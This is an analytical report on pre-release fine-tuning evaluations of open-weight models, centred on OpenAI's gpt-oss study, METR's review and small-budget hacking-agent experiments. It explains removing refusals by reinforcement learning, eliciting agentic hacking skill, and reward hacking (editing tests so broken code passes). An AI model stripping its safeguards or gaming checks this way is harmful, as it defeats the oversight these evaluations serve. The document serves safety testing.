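Most people who misuse a model will never have a million dollars to spend on computing. Testing with that budget exaggerates the danger from any one of them, and a developer who relies on the result may hold back a useful model over abilities that almost nobody would bring out. Small budgets also matter because far more people can find $20 than $5 million, so a danger that appears at $20 is much worse than the same danger at the top of OpenAI's range.

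Testers might assume the best-resourced attacker because one may be enough, since others can download what that attacker publishes. Without a limit, this reasoning leads to absurd budgets, because a wealthy government could retrain any model into almost anything. OpenAI's exclusion of adversaries who could train a comparable model from scratch suggests a reasonable limit. Such adversaries save money by downloading gpt-oss but gain little that they could not have built themselves. The limit rises with the cost of training the model. If a small model costs $500,000 to train from scratch, there is little point in assuming an attacker with $5 million, who could train one. The limit must also account for know-how, since some groups could pay for a training run but would not know how to carry it out.

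For a claim that a model is safe to release, the right attacker to assume is the strongest one below that limit. The result for a low-budget attacker is worth publishing alongside it. METR had asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the computing, expertise and data available to "low-resource actors". METR counts OpenAI's published threat model as meeting that request, but the threat model describes only a well-funded adversary.

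### Costly retraining by a well-meaning firm

The actor with the largest budget may intend no harm. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the threat model assumed, who might raise the model's dangerous capabilities deliberately or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's paper covers a smaller version of this problem, listing harmful capability as a possible by-product of fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity skills.

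This possibility is especially important for agentic capability, because many firms have a commercial reason to make a model better at finishing long tasks with tools, while few have one to make it better at planning biological attacks. If a firm spends $5 million on such training and publishes the weights, an attacker who spends another $20 training the improved model benefits from $5,000,020 of training.

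A developer could reply that the firm has made its own release decision and should do its own tests. The EU and California both took roughly that view of very large modifications, but smaller ones can fall below the legal threshold. On the conversion used above, a firm could spend more than $5 million retraining a model that took 10^25 operations to train without becoming its provider under the EU's indicative test. If the original developer also leaves such retraining out of its threat model, perhaps nobody tests for the result.

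Wei and colleagues cite legal research suggesting that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. Foreseeability is a sensible test even apart from the law. Firms routinely retrain open models into better agents, so the developer of a general model should assume an attacker can spend as much as firms already spend on such work. A developer is harder to blame for failing to anticipate a retraining run that costs nearly as much as the original model.

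### Budgets that grow after release

Published weights stay available while computing gets cheaper, training methods improve and other people share their training environments. A budget that was realistic on release day will therefore be too small later. If the cost of reaching a given result by fine-tuning halved every year, for example, an evaluator would have to spend $800,000 at release to match what an attacker could do with $100,000 three years later.

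Legal texts account for change mainly by requiring repeated review. SB 1047 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year and would have allowed a state agency to reset the computing thresholds from 2027. Under the EU guidelines, providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk continuously throughout the model's life, even if they release the weights under an open-source licence. These reviews can inform the next release, but published weights cannot be recalled, so the budget assumed for an open model has to allow for growth from the start.

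The assumed budget should grow only for as long as the model is likely to remain among the best that anyone can download, because rival models improve too. Two of the open models OpenAI used for comparison, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while it was preparing its release, too late for one set of its outside biology tests. If other developers' open models soon surpass a release without any fine-tuning, it hardly matters what someone could do with the older weights after five years of progress. A general model in a crowded field may stay among the best for only a short time, while a specialised model with few competitors may stay there much longer.

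## How an evaluator trains a model towards agency

After settling on an attacker budget, an evaluator first divides the available tasks into training, validation and test sets. The evaluator trains the model on the training tasks, uses the validation tasks to choose settings and decide when to stop, and keeps the test tasks for the end. To measure the fine-tuning gap, the evaluator gives the shipped model and the trained one the same test tasks, instructions and number of attempts.

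### Preparing the model and its tasks

Training starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during development. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss with capabilities similar to the released model's. Starting before the model is finished saves time, but the evaluator has to confirm that later changes made little difference. If the developer plans to publish both a base model and a chat version, the evaluator can do short trial runs from each to see which learns faster, since someone fine-tuning the model after release would choose that one.

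The evaluator next removes refusals. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving performance on a science benchmark. A model that hands long tasks back to the user needs similar training on ordinary requests. The evaluator should then repeat a general benchmark, because careless training can damage the abilities under test.

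Demonstrations then teach the model the tool format. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, recorded stronger open models attempting software repairs. The team discarded records with unreadable commands or calls to nonexistent tools. It then trained the smaller model to predict the reasoning and commands in each remaining record, but not the computer's replies, because an agent never has to write those.

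The number of demonstrations affects what the test measures. Peng's team used about 400 for a browser agent but 107,000 for the software agent, and reinforcement learning then added only about three percentage points to the software agent's score. From 107,000 examples, a model can learn a good deal of its teacher's skill as well as the format, so the evaluator should count the teacher as a helper model in the budget. A second run with only a few hundred demonstrations would help show how much of the gain depends on the teacher.

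For reinforcement learning, the evaluator puts each practice task in a sandbox, an isolated computer. Before paying for training, the evaluator should make sure each task's automatic checker accepts a known solution and rejects an attempt that does nothing.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, is widely used for this kind of training. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next action. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same task, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

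The model first makes G attempts at a task, and the checker gives attempt i a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how much better or worse each attempt did than the group. This is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation. Suppose that a model tries to repair a program four times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

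| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tests pass) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 (tests fail) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (tests fail) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (tests fail) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt. It adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts:

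min(r × Aᵢ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D.

Here r is the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Raising the probability of tokens in attempt 1 increases the total, as does lowering the probability of tokens in the other three. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one round of training can move the model. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in attempt 1 from 0.30 stops increasing the total at 0.36. For a token in a failed attempt that also started at 0.30, lowering the probability stops increasing the total at 0.24. D measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

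Attempt 1 may contain pointless commands, and this update makes them more likely too. But over many groups, pointless commands should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel. Useful commands appear more often in successes. After each update, the model makes new attempts and the cycle repeats.

The details of the algorithm can change the result greatly. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on a mathematics competition. With several changes, including a looser upper clip and different handling of overlong answers, the same base model reached 50%. An evaluator who stopped at plain GRPO would have underestimated what the model could learn. The team also dropped the drift penalty, because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where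 it started.

Another problem is that averaging over the tokens in each attempt reduces the penalty per token for long failures. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may partly explain why answers grow longer during training. An evaluator should therefore check whether an agent's longer attempts also succeed more often.

### Tasks the model never solves

If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every attempt then has an advantage of zero, and the reward does not move the weights in any direction. The same happens if all four succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G attempts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to

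√(k(G − k)) / G.

For four attempts, this factor is 0.43 with one success, 0.50 with two and zero with none or four.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a group of G attempts gives no signal with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. When p is 5%, that is about 81% of groups of four, 66% of groups of eight and 4% of groups of 64. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

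Making more attempts helps if success is rare, but not if its probability is zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before a group contains at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. This is 3 attempts when p is 50%, about 20 when it is 5% and about 100 when it is 1%.

Training on demonstrations can help a model succeed at a task it always fails. If this raises its success rate from zero to 10%, about 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success, and reinforcement learning can begin. Training on easier versions of the task can do the same. For example, an evaluator might tell the agent which file contains the fault, train it until it can usually write the repair, and then withhold the hint so that it has to learn to find the file.

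Another remedy is partial credit, such as a reward equal to the share of tests passed. This would separate near-misses, like many of the failed DeepSWE runs, from worse failures. But a model can learn to collect partial credit without finishing anything. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends starting with demonstrations and adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If the model exploits the extra rewards, Verma recommends giving them only when the result is correct.

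Researchers disagree about what to do with groups that give no signal. The DAPO team discards them and samples other tasks until the batch is full, which accounted for the last 8 points of its improvement. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the same technique raised costs without improving accuracy. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding these groups removes hard tasks in particular, and proposes giving those tasks more attempts instead. This approach suits an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's capability, since a model that practises only on moderately difficult tasks may never learn to do the hard ones.

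### Stopping, scoring and reporting

The reward on training tasks is a poor guide to when to stop. In one of Verma's runs, reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The evaluator should save checkpoints at regular intervals, test each on the validation tasks and keep the best. OpenAI used the hacking benchmark Cybench for validation and kept its professional-level challenges for the final test.

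The evaluator then runs the chosen checkpoint on the test tasks in several scaffolds. Scoring the other saved checkpoints as well gives a curve of score against compute, which is more useful than a single result because readers can find the score for the attacker budget that concerns them, whether $200 or $200,000. A score from partway through a long run may still understate what a smaller budget could achieve, because an attacker with that budget would choose settings suited to a short run.

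The computing total should include the computing used to produce demonstrations. Computing used to try out training settings should be reported separately, since an attacker who copies a published recipe avoids most of it. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should say so, because more training could raise it further.

### Checking that the gain is real

Leaked solutions can inflate the tuned score. An agent with a web browser may find a published answer, so OpenAI blocked sites and pages containing solutions to its hacking challenges. Solutions in the model's original training data are harder to deal with. They can even hide a gap between the shipped and tuned models' scores, because the shipped model will already do well on tasks it has memorised. Newly written test tasks avoid both problems.

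Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, such as by editing the tests so that a broken program passes. The tuned score will be too high if the test tasks have the same loophole, and may be too low if they don't, because the model learned to cheat during training instead of learning to do the tasks. The evaluator can run the checker on a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't access, and read a sample of the highest-reward records. When reward rises while accuracy falls, Verma advises looking at each component of the reward separately and auditing the agent's actions.

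A model can also become dependent on the scaffold used in training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that rely on one command format, on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier steps, or on its cues for when to reflect and stop. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in a scaffold called ZeroClaw gained 13.5 percentage points there but 4.6 in another, Codex. After training in three scaffolds, including Codex, it gained 20.3 points in Codex. An evaluator who trained only in ZeroClaw and tested only in Codex would have missed most of the possible gain.

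Demonstrations seem especially likely to cause this dependence. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in an unfamiliar scaffold. The version trained on demonstrations made valid submissions 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

An attacker needs only one scaffold that works, so the best score across several scaffolds is the right estimate of the ceiling. The evaluator should choose the scaffold on the validation tasks, because choosing it on the test tasks would favor scaffolds that scored well by chance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an automatic method that improved scaffolds using 45 tasks, then chose among them using 10 more. On 34 new tasks, the chosen scaffolds brought no average gain across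 three models.

Noise between runs is the remaining problem, and evaluators often measure only part of it. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran coding agents more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. A small gap in scores could therefore be due to chance. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, a test of 100 tasks with one attempt each can easily give a score 9 points too high or too low. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed with 500 samples.

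Results vary between training runs, and testing one trained model more times doesn't measure that variation. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) acknowledges that its three repetitions all tested the same trained model, so its confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs. An evaluator whose budget covers only one large run can repeat a smaller one several times to roughly estimate this variation. Attackers can train several models and keep the best, so the best run matters more than the average, provided the evaluator picks it by its validation score.

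### Who should do the training

The developer knows the model and usually has the best software for training it. But a developer who wants to publish benefits from finding a small gap, and a half-hearted run will produce one. Reviewing the developer's method, as METR did for gpt-oss, helps but can't reveal everything that went wrong in a run. Ideally, the developer carries out the largest run and an outside evaluator independently does a smaller one. If the outsider finds a larger gap with less money, the developer's run was not good enough.

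Outside evaluators need the weights to do this training, and developers may be reluctant to share them before launch. That reluctance is hard to justify when the developer plans to release the same weights to everyone a few weeks later. It makes more sense if the test might lead the developer to cancel the release, since a leaked copy would then matter a great deal. In that case, the outsider could work on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues also mention an interface through which people can fine-tune a model without receiving it. For agentic training, the interface would have to accept more than example data, because the model has to act in the evaluator's sandboxes and receive rewards from them. Outsiders can use the training code published by the DAPO and *Orchard* teams instead of the developer's, but their results may then fall short of what the developer's software could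 achieve.

Many small developers can afford a modest test, though they may not be able to afford a large one. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 sandboxes for ten days costs between $673 on discounted cloud machines and $10,305 on the most expensive service they priced. Eight H100s for the same ten days would add $4,800 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, for a total of roughly $5,500 to $15,000 before salaries, which could easily cost more than that, especially for a team that has never trained an agent. Sharing environments would reduce the work, and a company that lightly adapts someone else's open model could start from the original developer's results. A small company still couldn't afford a million-dollar test. If its model is strong enough to need one, a government institute or another funder would have to pay, or the company would have to limit its safety claims.

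A more serious objection is that the evaluator creates the dangerous model that the test is meant to warn about. Anyone who stole it would not have to do the training themselves. OpenAI kept its tuned weights private and described its methods only in general terms. An evaluator can go further by keeping the model on isolated machines, limiting who has access and deleting it once the records are complete. Deletion is most important when a bad result stops the release, because the tuned copy may then be the most dangerous version of the model.

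Evaluators can also use safer training tasks when testing for agency than when testing for biological or hacking skill. Repairing software and completing office tasks can teach a model to persist and recover from mistakes without teaching it to attack anyone. An evaluator can train on those tasks first and add dangerous ones only if the threat model requires them. The sandboxes still need strict limits on network access to avoid another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

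Lack of time before release is the weakest objection. Most of the work doesn't depend on the finished model, so the evaluator can build the environments early and rehearse the whole procedure on the developer's previous model. The developer can also offer the new model through its own servers while the evaluator continues training it. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before the weights are public. If the test isn't finished by the launch date, the developer can postpone publishing the weights.

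## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues published the results the same day. They call the method malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model before its release to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. The training clearly raised the model's scores in biology but made almost no measurable difference in cybersecurity, where the tasks call for an agent. The cybersecurity result could mean that the model had little left to gain, or that the training was badly suited to improving it.

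OpenAI tested whether an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could raise gpt-oss to the level that its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, calls High. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. The study's rankings date from August 2025, and newer models have since surpassed all four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and several OpenAI models stronger than o3.

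### What gpt-oss could do before the test

gpt-oss already worked as an agent. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning similar to o3's to teach the model to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer defines. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 69.1% for o3 and 49.3% for the smaller closed model o3-mini. On a customer-service benchmark that tests function calling, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8% and o3 scored 70.4%. The simulated attacker was therefore starting from an agent within a few points of o3 on ordinary tasks.

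### Refusals and biology

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals and reported scores for that version separately, so readers can see how much of a later gain came only from the model no longer refusing. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it biology questions and laboratory protocols.

The tuned model improved most on a set of long questions about making biological weapons, which the released model had refused to answer. It scored higher on them than the experts, who got about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the tuned model did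 about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the original training of gpt-oss. To see whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o4-mini from which they had removed the refusals. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general ability, and OpenAI had not cut its biology data this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, so an attacker may gain little by putting the missing data back. Wallace and colleagues still list further training on the filtered documents as something that might raise the scores.

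### The cybersecurity run

The training tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to break a cipher, exploit a flaw in a program or search digital evidence to recover hidden text called the flag. OpenAI collected public challenges from past competitions and sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It trained the model on 264 challenges from the two lower levels and an unsorted group, and held back the professional ones for the final test.

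The model worked in a terminal with common hacking tools installed, where it alternated between reasoning, running commands and reading their output. It also had a web browser. OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions, using o3 to compile the list, and saw no cheating through the browser.

OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at every challenge and reported pass@12. It also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole intrusion.

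| Network | Difficulty | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Online Retailer | Medium | Move between several machines using an unprotected server, a database flaw and leaked passwords |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | Easy | Find a misconfiguration in a small network and use it to gain higher access rights |
| Basic C2 | Easy | Set up remote control of an isolated machine despite restrictive network rules |
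| Azure SSRF | Easy | Make a badly written web server reveal cloud credentials, then use them to open a path to the target |
| Taint Shared Content | Easy | Chain several simple attacks, including tampering with shared content, in a mostly fixed order |

Fine-tuning slightly raised the model's score on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. The tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Every model scored 0% on the networks without hints.

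OpenAI's two accounts disagree about whether any model succeeded when given hints, which in this test meant a rough plan of the attack. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes with them. In the model card, OpenAI reports that no model solved any network even with hints. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card reports results for the release version, which may explain part of the difference. Both accounts agree that the models could not carry out an intrusion on their own.

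Because every model scored zero, the networks also could not measure a fine-tuning gap. If training had taken the model from completing one step of an intrusion to completing four out of five, its score would still have been zero. OpenAI ran 30 attempts per network, and a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 30 about 21% of the time. Giving credit for each completed step would have been more informative.

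A later OpenAI model also did better on puzzles than on whole intrusions. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.2-Codex had an average success rate of 80% on separate vulnerability-research tasks but completed no runs in the multi-stage scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex has since been overtaken too, so we can infer little about current agents from its failure. The result does suggest that a good score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can complete an intrusion, and that evaluators need to test both.

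### Other attempts to raise the score

The team tried three more methods on the professional challenges. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The team trained gpt-oss on records of a precursor of o3 solving high-school and unsorted challenges. They also tried having gpt-oss reword the records first, because a model can learn poorly from text unlike its own. Neither the original nor the reworded records helped.

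In another experiment, the scaffold prompted the model for several possible commands at each step and had it choose the best one, which helped only slightly. Wallace and colleagues also looked at giving the model a larger number of complete attempts. They report that none of the three methods added more than four percentage points.

They then estimated how many attempts it would take to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Repeated attempts at one challenge tend to fail for the same reason, so the usual formula for pass@k would be too optimistic. The team used

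pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, each extra attempt adds less. For example, with p at 10%, reaching 75% takes about 13 attempts when α is 1 and about 173 when α is 0.5. Fitting this curve to the model's scores gave an estimate of 367 attempts per challenge.

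That number is very uncertain. If the fit used the 16 attempts per challenge that the model card describes, it extrapolates to more than 20 times that many attempts. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge, but it may never reach 75% if it lacks the skill for many of them. The authors think a well-funded group could make hundreds of attempts in private, such as when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

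### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain by comparing it with the biology run, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser. Removing refusals did not help with hacking because the original model never refused a cybersecurity task. Browsing did not help either. After training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time.

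Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limit on commands, spent too long on slow ones, or stopped early and guessed the answer. It also had trouble with the format of tool calls, made too little use of hints on the networks, and dropped promising approaches too soon. The authors are not surprised that hacking practice did not fix these problems, since the model had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills.

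This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that more agent training would have failed. If poor time management was holding the model back, the obvious next step was to train it on long tasks with strict time limits, in software repair or system administration as well as hacking. OpenAI trained it on 264 security puzzles instead. An agent can learn to manage its time from puzzles, but only if they are long enough for poor time management to matter.

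Many of the 264 challenges may also have been too easy. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school challenges because they are too simple to reveal much about risk, and gpt-oss did well on them before the training. Challenges that the model solved on every attempt would have given group-based reinforcement learning no signal, and OpenAI doesn't report how many there were. It acknowledges that the dataset was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. It also used a simple scaffold, although other researchers had improved hacking agents by having one model delegate parts of a task to others.

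OpenAI also did not report how much compute the cybersecurity run used. It assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but readers can't tell whether the run came close to that amount. If the run used far less, the result applies to a much weaker attacker.

Using pass@12 could also hide some improvement. If training doubled the model's chance of solving a challenge in one attempt from 20% to 40%, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to nearly 100%. The doubling would matter a great deal to an attacker with a single chance at a live target. Gains on harder challenges would be easier to see, since doubling a 2% chance raises pass@12 from about 22% to 39%. The flat result is therefore stronger evidence that training made few hard challenges solvable than that it left the model's reliability unchanged.

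The experiment shows that practice on a few hundred hacking puzzles is unlikely to greatly improve an agent as well trained as gpt-oss. Supervised fine-tuning also failed, which supports this conclusion because it is a different training method and used a strong teacher. But it used many of the same puzzles, so both methods could have failed for lack of suitable tasks. The results are much weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve by spending millions of dollars on longer and more varied practice.

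### Why the result doesn't carry over to an untrained agent

OpenAI had already done most of the agent training before it measured the fine-tuning gap, so its experiment measured roughly the gain from hacking practice. If another developer released a model with similar knowledge but trained it only to answer questions, an attacker would have to supply the agent training as well as the hacking practice. That model's fine-tuning gap would also include everything it could gain from learning to use tools, recover from errors and persist at a task.

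A developer who releases a model as a tool rather than an agent should expect fine-tuning to produce a result more like OpenAI's in biology than its result in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss refused some of the biology questions and had room to improve at browsing, and its scores rose substantially once OpenAI had addressed both. A model released as a tool has similar gaps by design.

An attacker could probably also afford the missing agent training. OpenAI puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at $2.50 an hour. Even if agent training cost as much as that entire run, it would fit within a seven-figure budget. Expertise and practice environments might be harder to get.

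Of OpenAI's risk categories, AI self-improvement is the closest to general agentic capability and the only one for which OpenAI did no special fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in this category if it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' position in 2024. Wallace and colleagues argue that fine-tuning would add little here because the model's original training included many software and research tasks.

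OpenAI did have scores for the released model and the version without refusals. For example, on a test that asks models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss scored two percentage points below o4-mini. These scores support OpenAI's judgement that the model was not close to High, but they don't test the claim that fine-tuning would add little. The cybersecurity result gives that claim some indirect support. The failures in time management and tool use suggest otherwise, because training on long research and software tasks would exercise those skills. A run aimed at self-improvement would have been the most useful for judging how much agency fine-tuning can add.

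### Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, and this affects its conclusion about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. Let S be a model's shipped score and T the best score it reaches after tuning. OpenAI's comparison gives

measured lead = T(gpt-oss) − S(rival).

But an attacker can tune the rival as well, so the lead that matters is

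actual lead = T(gpt-oss) − T(rival).

An attacker can always leave the rival unchanged, so the best score the attacker can get from it, T(rival), is never lower than its untuned score, S(rival). The measured lead of gpt-oss therefore exceeds its actual lead by the rival's fine-tuning gap, T(rival) − S(rival). For example, if tuned gpt-oss scores 60% and an untuned rival scores 57%, gpt-oss appears to be 3 points ahead. If the same training would add 8 points to the rival's score, gpt-oss is actually 5 points behind.

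This bias exaggerates how much the release adds, so it works against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The browser has the same effect, because the tuned gpt-oss had one in OpenAI's internal biology tests and the three rivals did not. Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently combines DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. They acknowledge underestimating the rivals and expect most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss. On some biology tests an untuned rival still matched the tuned gpt-oss, which makes a strong case that the release added little in the skills tested.

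The bias makes the comparison less informative where gpt-oss was ahead. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, both the released and the tuned versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than rival open-weight models. Tuning the rivals might have closed that gap, but nobody tested this.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the released versions of rival models, and found that on most tests at least one rival scored about the same. This comparison is less reliable as a guide to what attackers could do, even though it looks fairer because neither side had extra training. Two models with the same score at release can improve by very different amounts when fine-tuned. If gpt-oss improved more than its rivals, the comparison would understate what its release added.

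In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison model, so the experiment can't show whether gpt-oss was a better hacking agent than the open models already available. Wallace and colleagues' conclusion that gpt-oss did not substantially advance the open frontier is about biology. When the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they concluded more broadly that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. For cybersecurity, that judgement rests on the model's scores, which were modest and below those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI could monitor and withdraw.

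### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the final experiments. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results and transcripts from the same method applied to o4-mini. METR checked the design of the experiment but did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as highly urgent. It later counted how many OpenAI had carried out.

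| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** |

According to METR, OpenAI counts 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than the table shows. The difference may be an urgent recommendation about risk thresholds that METR considers only partially addressed. METR counts the other five urgent recommendations as implemented. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers.

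The review improved the experiment. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also added the training data with planted protocol errors and, in response to the reviewers, tried the scaffold that chooses among several commands. But it declined to use that kind of scaffold across all its evaluations because it expected little further gain. Four of the nine recommendations that METR does not count as implemented were for additional evaluations, which might have revealed weaknesses that better training on the existing tests could not.

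METR's remaining concern is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification could depend on that one test. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

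METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference was in METR's discussion of the threshold criteria, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

Some of the thresholds for individual tests are public. For example, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold on the new troubleshooting test, and every model fell short of it. OpenAI has not published how it combines such results into a verdict. METR would prefer that OpenAI publish its thresholds in advance and keep them the same across releases. If new tests make changes necessary, METR suggests showing the revised thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. Outsiders can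 see that the tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they cannot check how much better either model would have to be before OpenAI called it High.

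## Experiments with small, fixed budgets

OpenAI's training barely changed how well gpt-oss could hack, but Wei and colleagues raised a hacking agent's success rate by more than 40% with only 8 GPU-hours. Most of the gain came from letting the agent try again after it failed. Fine-tuning, their only method that changed the model's weights, made no clear difference on the test tasks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Zora Che, Stephen Casper and others, 2025) found that very little fine-tuning could have a large effect, but the effect was on knowledge the model had before the researchers tried to remove it.

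### A hacking agent on 8 GPU-hours

The Princeton-led team started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, and ran it in a scaffold made for capture-the-flag puzzles. They removed the scaffold's option to give up so that the agent would keep working. The puzzles came from InterCode CTF, which contains 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Ten were unsolvable, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer worked. The team split the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

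The unmodified agent had up to 20 rounds to act and read the result. On average, it solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. The team then tried five ways to improve it without help from a person or a stronger model.

Repeated sampling gives the agent more attempts at the same task, and a higher round limit lets each attempt run longer. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its latest failed attempt and writes one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the task description before the next attempt. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls how the agent takes each step, and the team scores every version on the development tasks. For self-training, the team ran the agent once on the development tasks and fine-tuned the model on the records of its 33 successful attempts.

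Wei's team plotted most of the resulting scores without listing them, so the percentages below are approximations from their counts of failed tasks.

| Method | Attempts per task | Test tasks solved | What 8 GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|---|
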